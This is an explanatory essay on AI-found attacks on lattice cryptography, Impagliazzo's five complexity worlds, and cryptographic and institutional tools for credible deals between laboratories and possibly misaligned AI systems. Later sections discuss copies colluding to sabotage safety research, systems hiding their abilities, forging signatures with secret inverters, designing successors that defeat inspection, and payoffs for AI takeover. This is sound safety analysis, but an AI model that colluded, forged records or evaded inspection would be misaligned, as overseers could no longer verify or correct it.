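In Regev's original encryption scheme, the public key includes a large table of random numbers. ML-KEM divides the table into blocks and picks only the first row of each block at random. Each later row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign changed. For example, if the first row of a block is (3, 1, 4, 2), the next two are (−2, 3, 1, 4) and (−4, −2, 3, 1). In the smallest version of ML-KEM, 1,024 random numbers determine all 262,144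 entries in the table. Cryptographers call lattices with this kind of repetition "structured".

If n is the size of a block and the number of blocks stays fixed, the new algorithm takes n^(c · log n) steps for some constant c. Such a running time is called quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The table compares it with an exponential attack, using made-up constants and logarithms to base 2:

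| Block size n | Exponential attack, 2^(n/2) steps | Quasi-polynomial attack, n^(20 · log n) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1280 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2000 |
| 8,192 | 2^4096 | 2^3380 |
| 65,536 | 2^32768 | 2^5120 |

With these constants, the new attack is faster only once the block size reaches several thousand, whereas ML-KEM and ML-DSA use a block size of 256.

Anthropic had shared its results on 16 November with several members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, or about 10^301. NPR reported that the attacker would need "21000" qubits,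 evidently 2^1000 without the superscript. The group's figure also counts operations, not qubits, as CIRG member Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM confirms in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

The stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and use more blocks, which is also not the growth assumed in the table. The exponent in the attack's running time rises with the number of blocks, so the speed-up doesn't apply to how these standards reach higher security.

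This algorithm is of no practical use to a spy, but it bears more directly on the five worlds than the HAWK attack does, because the worlds depend on how running times grow. It still does not break a family of assumptions as defined, because it runs in quasi-polynomial rather than polynomial time and needs a quantum computer. The group reports that Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme.

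It also found no better attack of either kind on unstructured lattices, where the whole table is random. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports the company as saying that the quantum algorithm lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones. Regev's encryption works with unstructured lattices, so public-key encryption would survive even if structured lattices failed completely, though with longer keys. FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme, has public keys of about 9.6 kilobytes at its lowest security level, compared with 0.8 kilobytes for ML-KEM.

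Researchers had already disagreed about this risk. The designers of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, noted that the best known attacks did not use the structure. Bernstein quoted this on the cr.yp.to blog in June 2026 and objected that discussions of "module" structure cover only one aspect of what an attacker could use in ML-KEM. The November algorithm does use the structure, but the best attacks at real key sizes still do not.

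The review group expects the attack to improve further but doesn't know whether it will work on keys of practical size. It recommends using the largest keys each application can support and building systems whose algorithms are easy to replace. It also encourages hybrids, which combine keys from two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. It asks AI companies to publish their failed attempts. These reports would make failed attacks better evidence, because outsiders cannot now tell whether a scheme resisted a serious attempt or nobody made one.

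### The undisclosed discovery of December

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of classified and military systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers. Its press release refers to discoveries by AI companies that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The NSA and two other agencies added in a joint statement that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

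The discovery is apparently not the lattice algorithm. A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needs a quantum computer. The NSA also still requires the largest versions of the lattice standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*.

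The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, whom Tsai quotes, infers that the discovery concerns 256-bit elliptic curves. Many websites and messaging apps use a version of Diffie–Hellman in which points on such a curve replace the powers of a number. The best published attack on these curves takes an ordinary computer about 2^128 steps, so the keys can be much shorter than RSA keys. Valsorda thinks that RSA and 384-bit curves might still serve as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, says he was briefed on the matter and advises people to assume that anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Nobody has confirmed Valsorda's account or Prince's.

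If 384-bit curves remain safe for now, the discovery is probably not a fast polynomial-time attack on all elliptic curves. An attack that took n^12 steps on an n-bit curve would need only about 130 times as long for 384 bits as for 256. Breaking elliptic curves would still leave lattices and codes as possible bases for public-key cryptography, so it would not rule out Cryptomania.

The secrecy makes this discovery hard to use as evidence. AI Frontiers had warned in September that a company that broke public-key encryption might have to keep the result secret, as intelligence agencies have done with their own discoveries. In this case the public knows that an attack exists, but outside researchers cannot examine it or test whether it extends to other schemes.

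### Why one-way functions look safer than public keys

AI Frontiers argues that we should take Minicrypt seriously. Almost any function that scrambles its input thoroughly seems hard to invert, and there are so many ways to scramble that a single method is unlikely to reverse them all. Key agreement needs operations with a precise mathematical structure, and researchers know only a few such operations. The commentary suggests that any structure clean enough to let two strangers agree on a secret may also let an eavesdropper find it.

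Green similarly distinguishes ciphers from public-key schemes. He compares designing a cipher like AES to dragging a tractor into quicksand and then burying it under cement. A public-key scheme, however, needs a trapdoor that lets only one person reverse the calculation, and he thinks too few people have studied the known trapdoors to be sure that no good attacks remain. He still thinks this is a good time for AI to become skilled at finding attacks, because the internet is replacing its public-key algorithms anyway. He would not think so if AI broke all the candidates or if we live in Minicrypt.

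AI Frontiers gives several reasons to expect more attacks. Whether an attack recovers the key is a clear signal for training AI models, and weakened versions of a cipher can serve as exercises of increasing difficulty. Human experts are scarce. The main online archive for cryptography received about 2,300 papers in 2025, so perhaps only a few hundred people work on any one branch of post-quantum encryption. NIST estimates that replacing an algorithm takes 10 to 20 years. If new attacks arrived faster than that, people in Cryptomania could end up without usable public-key encryption and have to exchange keys as they would in Minicrypt.

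The lattice cryptographers in the review group draw calmer conclusions from the November papers. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports what they told Fortune. Christopher Peikert said that Anthropic had found no better attack on the standards and that unstructured lattices looked more secure as a result. Daniele Micciancio warned that companies that stopped their migration would still be using RSA, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that people could come to trust cryptography more only if the best AI models attempted to break it. Aaronson told NPR that he saw "a period of enormous volatility for cryptography".

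The November algorithm supports only a weak form of the argument from structure. It exploits the repetition that makes keys short, and key agreement does not need this repetition. An attack would support the claim that key agreement is impossible only if it also worked on random tables, where the two parties rely only on small errors staying small when they combine their numbers.

Structure can also justify confidence. Ajtai and Regev could link typical instances of their problems to the hardest ones because lattices have so much structure. Nobody has a comparable result for AES, which people trust because all attacks so far have failed.

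A cipher can be broken if it has too few rounds of scrambling. Anthropic reports a preliminary result on LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 steps. Mythos Preview's attack on the same 13 rounds needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher is unaffected, and designers can usually respond to such attacks by adding rounds, whereas no similar change would protect RSA from an efficient factoring method.

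The number of candidates for one-way functions is also less reassuring than it seems, because an efficient NP solver would invert them all, however messy they are. If 100 candidates each had an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail would be 1 in 2^100. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that such a solver exists, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 per cent.

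### Opinions on P versus NP after October

The algorithms that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis are general methods of this kind, because they apply to all logical formulas with short clauses. OpenAI and Anthropic both date their discovery to 16 October. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the computer-checked version of OpenAI's proof gives a time bound slightly weaker than the paper's but still enough to refute the hypothesis. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, who lead the independent review, asked readers not to treat their involvement as certification.

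The improvement is very small at any realistic size. Ignoring constant factors, the running time that Brunner and colleagues give has half the exponent of trying every assignment only when the formula has 2^256 variables. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that Williams asked OpenAI early on whether the result affected encryption, and that the company was reasonably confident the result did not break any encryption. The review group does mention attacks on structured lattices that follow from OpenAI's result and run on ordinary computers, but these attacks take only slightly less than exponential time.

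In William Gasarch's polls of researchers, the share who believed that P ≠ NP rose from 61 per cent in 2002 to 83 per cent in 2012 and 88 per cent in 2019. Among those he counted as experts in 2019, it was 99 per cent. These polls predate the 2026 results. Aaronson has changed his estimate only slightly since those results.

Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough* reproduces a summary, written by Claude, that includes two further opinions attributed to people close to the October result. Williams reportedly said that computer scientists should give more weight to the possibility that P = NP, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly still thought that P = NP was probably false.

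## Promises with superintelligent systems in each world

An AI system that finds attacks on cryptography may also be a party to an agreement. The tools available to a superintelligent system, one far better than human experts at finding algorithms and proofs, still depend on which of the five worlds we live in, because the same mathematics applies to it as to everyone else. The proposals for deals with AI systems discussed below do not address the five worlds, so the claims here about each world are inferences from the results above.

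### One agreement in five worlds

A laboratory guards its confidential files with a program that should never release one to a person without permission. The laboratory believes a superintelligent system knows an input that would make the program release a file to such a person. It offers the system 1,000 hours of computing time, for any harmless project, if the system discloses such an input by 1 March. *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, lists security flaws among the things a laboratory could buy from an AI system in this way.

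The system doesn't want to reveal the flaw and then go unpaid, and the laboratory doesn't want to pay for nothing. Assume for now that the system runs on a computer that the laboratory cannot read. The two sides proceed as follows:

1. They negotiate the terms over a line that competitors can tap.
2. The laboratory signs its offer.
3. The system commits to the input and sends the commitment to the laboratory.
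4. The system proves in zero knowledge that the sealed input makes the program release a file without permission. This is an NP statement, because anyone who has the input and the random bits of the commitment can check it by running the program.
5. The laboratory transfers the computing time to an outside foundation, which passes it on if the system opens the commitment by 1 March and otherwise returns it.

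The table shows which tool serves each step:

| Step | Cryptomania | Minicrypt | Algorithmica, Heuristica, Pessiland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private negotiation | Key agreement | A short key delivered by hand | A one-time pad delivered by hand |
| Signed offer | Signature | Signature | Copies in several archives, or tags for an arbitrator chosen in advance |
| Sealed disclosure | Commitment | Commitment | Pieces of the input held by several keepers |
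| Proof of the flaw | Zero-knowledge proof | Zero-knowledge proof | The keepers run the program jointly |
| Payment | Foundation | Foundation | Foundation |

Without one-way functions, the keepers replace both the commitment and the proof. They run the program on the shared input and announce only whether it released a file. This is slow because each keeper sends a piece to every other keeper for each multiplication, which takes 42 messages with seven keepers. But as long as most of the keepers are honest, an inverter does not help anyone read the input.

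The last row is the same in every world because cryptography secures the record of a promise but does not ensure that the promise is kept. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the sealed input works, but it does not show that the flaw the system disclosed is its most serious or its only one.

The disclosure is also worth more in some worlds than in others. In Algorithmica, and probably in Heuristica, the laboratory can find the flaw itself by running a solver on its program. In Pessiland, the laboratory may be unable to find an accidental flaw. A system that had found one after a long search could offer to trade the disclosure, but the two sides would have to trade without signatures or commitments.

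Information about past events can stay valuable in every world. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives the example of a retired system that reveals where its copies secretly colluded to sabotage safety research, in exchange for resources it can use later. A solver cannot deduce such events from a program's text, and a zero-knowledge proof can confirm them only if an algorithm can check the claim against existing records.

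### When only one side has an inverter

Impagliazzo assumes that everyone in a world knows the algorithms that exist there, but a superintelligent system might find one years before anyone else. If one-way functions exist, no system can invert them efficiently, however intelligent it is. If they don't exist, the system could find efficient inverters and use them to forge signatures and change the values it had committed to, while others still trusted the signatures and commitments. The laboratory could face the same problem in Minicrypt or Cryptomania if the system found a fast attack on the laboratory's particular scheme.

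In the example, the system could forge the laboratory's signature on an offer of a million hours. The foundation would find the signature valid, so the laboratory's truthful denial would look like an attempt to break its word. Once people suspect that an inverter exists, the laboratory can also sign an offer, regret it and claim that the system forged it.

The parties can adapt their commitments to this danger. If one party is likely to hold the inverter, the guarantee that protects against it should be statistical, because a statistical guarantee holds no matter what that party can compute.

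Suppose that before they negotiate, the laboratory seals the highest price it would pay and the system seals the lowest it would accept. If the system is more likely to have an inverter, the laboratory should seal its price with a statistically hiding commitment, so that the system cannot read it, and insist that the system use a statistically binding one, so that the system cannot change its price after seeing the laboratory's. If the laboratory is more likely to have an inverter, perhaps because another of its systems has found one, the two sides should swap commitment types.

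The two sides may disagree about which type of commitment to use for the sealed flaw. The laboratory wants statistical binding because it worries that the system will find an inverter before 1 March and replace the flaw with a trivial one. The system wants statistical hiding because the laboratory would still have the unopened commitment on file if the deal collapsed, and a later system could otherwise read it. A commitment cannot be both statistically binding and statistically hiding, so if neither side gives way, they need keepers.

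The same choice arises for the zero-knowledge proof, which consists largely of commitments. These can be either statistically binding, which protects the laboratory from a false proof, or statistically hiding, which protects the system's secret.

Statistical binding also depends on the source of the random numbers. If the system controls the laboratory's random-number generator, it can choose the 384-bit string R in Naor's scheme so that it can open its commitment either way without an inverter. R will still look random to the laboratory. To prevent this, the laboratory can generate R by tossing a coin 384 times, which takes about half an hour at five seconds per toss.

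### Why signatures leave no such choice

Signatures that anyone can check cannot be statistically secure against forgery. Statistically secure schemes work only for verifiers fixed in advance, so an arbitrator who joins later cannot check the signatures.

However, a signature scheme can help a key's owner expose a forgery. Eugène van Heyst and Torben Pedersen designed such a scheme for single messages in 1992. Many secret keys match each public key, and different keys produce different signatures for the same message. A forger who has an inverter can find one of these keys, but he does not know which one the owner has, so his signature almost certainly differs from the one she would have produced.

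The owner can then sign the forged message herself and show both signatures to an arbitrator. Together they reveal a secret exponent that nobody should be able to compute, just as two openings of a Pedersen commitment do, which proves that someone has broken the scheme. But an owner who has an inverter can compute the exponent herself and disown a genuine signature. The scheme therefore suits a laboratory that worries the system will forge its signature, but the system should not accept it if the laboratory might disown its own. A forged signature still passes the check, and the foundation may have paid before the owner notices.

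Outside evidence is more useful. A forger who finds an inverter in 2035 can sign an offer and date it 2027, but he cannot add it to what archives received in 2027. If the laboratory deposits every genuine offer with several archives on the day it signs, an arbitrator can reject any offer missing from the archives.

The system might also sell the inverter itself. To test whether the system has one, the laboratory can draw a random x, send f(x) and ask for any input that gives that output. A few correct answers are convincing, and the laboratory learns almost nothing about the method because it already knows an answer to each question. A failed test proves little, because the system could answer wrongly on purpose to keep its advantage. The two sides should not use a signature or commitment based on f for this deal.

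### Inspecting the promiser

The worlds that lack signatures make it easier to check programs or predict their behaviour, so a promise there might rest on inspecting the party that makes it. Suppose the system promises not to send anything over the internet before 1 March. In Algorithmica, the laboratory could use a solver to check whether any input would make the system break this promise within a given number of steps. If no such input exists, the laboratory does not need to rely on the system's promise.

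Inspection favours whoever can see the other side's code. The laboratory may be able to read the system's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The system cannot inspect the laboratory's employees in this way, and may see only the code that they choose to show it. The laboratory could have a short program control the payment and let the system check that program, but an employee could still switch off the computer running the program.

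The result also applies only to the weights the laboratory checked. Training can change them, or someone can replace the system. Inspectors would normally compare a short digest of the current weights with a digest of the checked ones. But collision-resistant hash functions cannot exist without one-way functions, so a digest is unreliable in the worlds where inspection is most powerful.

In every world, an inspector can use a tag computed with a secret number to detect changes to a system's file. For a system with a trillion two-byte weights, the inspector can compute a 16-byte tag from the two-terabyte file with the polynomial method that Bernstein describes. If somebody later changes the file without knowing the secret number, the chance that the tag still matches is at most about 3 in 10^27. But the inspector must read the whole file with his own equipment and make sure that it is the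 one in use.

Running time is a harder limit. A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens, and each token takes about two operations per weight, or 2 · 10^12 operations for this system. Suppose a solver takes n^2 steps to check a computation of n operations. A computer that performs 10^18 steps per second would take about 46 days to check a single token for all possible inputs, and about 130 billion years to check a run of a million tokens. If the solver took only n steps, the longer check would take about two seconds. Algorithmica guarantees only that the running time is polynomial, so inspection could be possible in principle but take too long to be useful.

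In Heuristica, the check may also fail if the system designs its own successor and searches for weights that the solver cannot handle. A system that controls more computers than the laboratory might be able to complete that search.

In Pessiland, the laboratory cannot check all inputs, but it can learn to predict the system. If the system's description is two terabytes long, Hirahara and Nanashima's limit on the number of predictions that are off by more than 0.1 is about 1.6 · 10^15. At one prediction per second, the learner could be off by that much every time for 50 million years without exceeding the limit. A real learner might do far better, but even a few errors are enough for a system that behaves predictably until it benefits from breaking its promise.

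If only the system has a solver, the laboratory can ask it to inspect the program that guards the files for flaws. The system can prove that a flaw exists by showing it. If it reports that there is none, the laboratory cannot verify the report unless the system also hands over the solver or another proof.

### Copies as keepers

If the two sides use seven copies of one AI system as keepers, the copies are likely to fail together. If each of seven independent keepers has a 5 per cent chance of becoming dishonest, the chance that at least four become dishonest is about 1 in 5,200. If seven copies always make the same decision, the chance is 5 per cent, about 260 times higher. A single misleading message or change to the weights could also affect all of them.

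The copies have identical weights, but each receives a different piece of the secret. They would have to communicate to read it early, so keeping them on separate, isolated machines gives some protection. But copies may recognise signals from one another that people would miss. Redwood Research includes such signals among the things a laboratory could pay a system to reveal. Isolation also does not help if all seven copies withhold their pieces on the agreed date. Using different systems from different companies would be safer, although they could still share training data and weaknesses.

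If a thousand copies of a system can use one signing key, a signature identifies the key but not the copy that agreed, which leaves open who is bound by the promise. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that a system may also act as if it had different goals under different prompts. Redwood Research suggests adding a summary of the deal to later prompts, or training the system on documents about it, to inform other copies of what one copy has promised.

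The law could also treat a group of AI systems as one party. *How to Count AIs* proposes an "algorithmic corporation" that people own and AI systems run, and that can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. In the example, such a corporation could hold the signing key and receive the computing time, and would remain the same party when individual copies stopped running.

### How a system can tell that an offer is real

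So far we have assumed that the system runs on a computer the laboratory cannot read. In practice, the laboratory usually runs the system, so it can read the system's memory and control its inputs. The system then cannot keep a signing key secret from the laboratory. Even a statistically hiding commitment cannot hide the flaw, because the laboratory can read it before the system commits to it.

The system also cannot be sure that it has checked the laboratory's signature. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden considers a public key that the model would know, with the matching secret key held by only a few people. He knows of no scheme that a language model could check without outside tools. If the model relies on a tool, the laboratory can tamper with the tool so that it reports a false signature as valid.

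Finnveden proposes an "honesty string" instead. The company chooses a fixed piece of text, promises to tell the truth whenever it includes that text in a message to the model, and removes the text from everyone else's messages. The string can be public because its security depends on the filter. Anyone who gets past the filter can attach the string to any message, whereas a digital signature is valid only for the message it signs. The scheme does not directly need a one-way function, so it could work in all five worlds, but the company must still protect the filter from intruders.

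Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) develops this idea into rules that a company could adopt. Only designated administrators may place statements between a pair of honesty tags. The company filters out similar strings, logs every known use of the tags and publishes a quarterly report on compliance. False statements may appear between the tags in pretraining data. The company may also use false tagged statements to test a model that must withstand every kind of input, but it must train that model not to trust the tags. A company could still delete an awkward entry from its own log, so outside archives should receive a copy of each entry as it is made.

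Such rules are necessary because companies routinely test models' behaviour in invented situations. A system that receives an offer may suspect another test. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* reports that developers can implant plausible false beliefs by training a model on tens of thousands of made-up documents. It argues that a system that does AI research inside a company would know how difficult such deception is and could judge whether a large body of evidence was too hard to fake. But the company can also falsify the system's experiments, so the system's knowledge makes deception harder but doesn't rule it out.

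A related argument appears in the discussion of *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*. A laboratory that restricts a system to short, filtered texts can easily fake an emailed promise. Deceiving the system is harder if it can browse the internet freely and hold a video call with the person who made the promise. In Algorithmica, however, even the video call could be an imitation. Unrestricted internet access also makes the system harder for people to monitor.

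Negotiating can be risky for the system even if the offer is real. By asking for a price, it may reveal that its goals differ from the laboratory's, and the laboratory could use this against it without paying. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests telling every system to negotiate as if its goals differed, so that negotiating reveals nothing. It also suggests giving the system a private place to think. In Cryptomania, the two sides could then use secure computation to learn only whether their price limits overlap. Without that privacy, the laboratory could read the system's limit directly.

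### Who delivers the benefit

The proposals rely mainly on institutions and people to keep the promise. Redwood Research proposes that the laboratory donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people could judge whether the system had kept its side of the deal. To make that judgment possible, the foundation would have to ensure that someone stores the system's weights, its important conversations and records of its actions.

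These records may have to remain trustworthy for decades, while the system and its successors get better at mathematics. By the time anyone judges the deal, several AI systems might be able to forge the signatures on the records or produce false records with the same digest. Statistically secure tags would protect a record only if an arbitrator kept the secret numbers safe for the whole period. Copies in independent archives are a better basis for a judgement made that late. Encryption with a short key might eventually be broken, so the archives can encrypt confidential records with a one-time pad and divide the pad among keepers.

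*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests a way around the fact that an AI system cannot sue. A laboratory would sign ordinary contracts with several people whom the system trusts. Each would publicly recommend that AI systems work for the laboratory. If the systems complied, the laboratory would have to pay these people, who would promise to spend the money as the systems wished. A court could enforce the contracts, but not the people's promises to the systems. The author adds in the discussion that most of the credibility will come from the habits of particular people, not from legal or cryptographic mechanisms.

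The parties can avoid some of this uncertainty by exchanging things at once. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours payments that the system can verify quickly and the laboratory cannot take back. The laboratory should likewise buy things it can check immediately, such as evidence that a system has been hiding its abilities. The flaw in the example fits this advice, because the laboratory can test the input within seconds of receiving it. A promise not to sabotage future research does not fit, because the laboratory cannot immediately check whether the system will keep it.

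Finnveden also proposes compensating systems that lose out by helping people, especially if someone deceived them about the situation. A system would then have less reason to worry about whether an offer was genuine. But the company can only offer compensation that it controls. He gives the example of a system that gives up an 80 per cent chance of taking over the world, for which no company could offer a comparable reward.

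This limits how far the proposals apply to superintelligent systems. Redwood Research focuses on systems that secretly pursue their own goals but have at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future. A system that could find an inverter before any human expert might have much better prospects without a deal, so the systems most able to forge promises may also have the least reason to keep them.

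### Trades and truces

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. A signature would help a court establish what the parties agreed, and the court could then order the laboratory to provide the 1,000 hours it promised. For ordinary trades, the two sides would therefore need signatures or witnesses, and a court that both expect to obey.

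A pact in which people and AI systems promise not to attack each other is different, because a successful attack might leave nobody to sue. Salib and Goldstein use a simple game to show why each side might attack:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Signing a pact does not change these payoffs, even in Cryptomania. A deposit could change them if each side forfeited more than 2,000 by attacking, because 5,000 minus the deposit would be less than 3,000. But Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains control of everything that survives the conflict, which would include the deposit.

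They expect more from a large number of small contracts. Each trade leaves both sides slightly better off, so the expected value of future trade can grow to exceed what either side would gain by attacking. This argument requires people to keep having something AI systems want for a long time. A commenter on *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* objects that a sufficiently advanced system will always gain more by breaking a deal than by keeping it. The author replies that the proposal is meant for systems that cannot yet take over.

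### Checking a treaty on AI training

States face similar problems when they make promises about AI. *Law-Following AI 3* gives the example of two leading nations that agree not to race towards artificial general intelligence and to share the economic gains. The agreement covers what each nation will do later, when one may be far more powerful than the other. The post argues that AI systems that simply carry out their users' intentions would have incentives to break the law, which would make such promises harder to believe. A signature cannot fix this, but inspectors might be able to verify some of what the states do.

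In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect forbidden training runs. Software on AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to show inspectors how it produced those weights. Inspectors would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly gather a large number of them.

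The states would not want to hand over the weights, so each chip could record a short digest of them and sign it. Daily copies of a two-terabyte file would take up 730 terabytes a year, while daily 32-byte digests would take up less than 12 kilobytes. The digests have to be collision-resistant, because otherwise a state could prepare a permitted run and a forbidden one whose weights had the same digest. Minicrypt might therefore support the signatures but not the digests.

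Without one-way functions, the inspectors could install sealed devices that compute tags with secret numbers. They could later ask for a stored file and check whether it matches its tag. This would work even if the inspected state had an inverter, but anyone who opened a device without leaving a trace could learn its secret number and make a false file match. The inspectors would have to guard the devices or examine them regularly. They would still need to track the chips, since no tag or digest can reveal a training run on hardware they do not know about.
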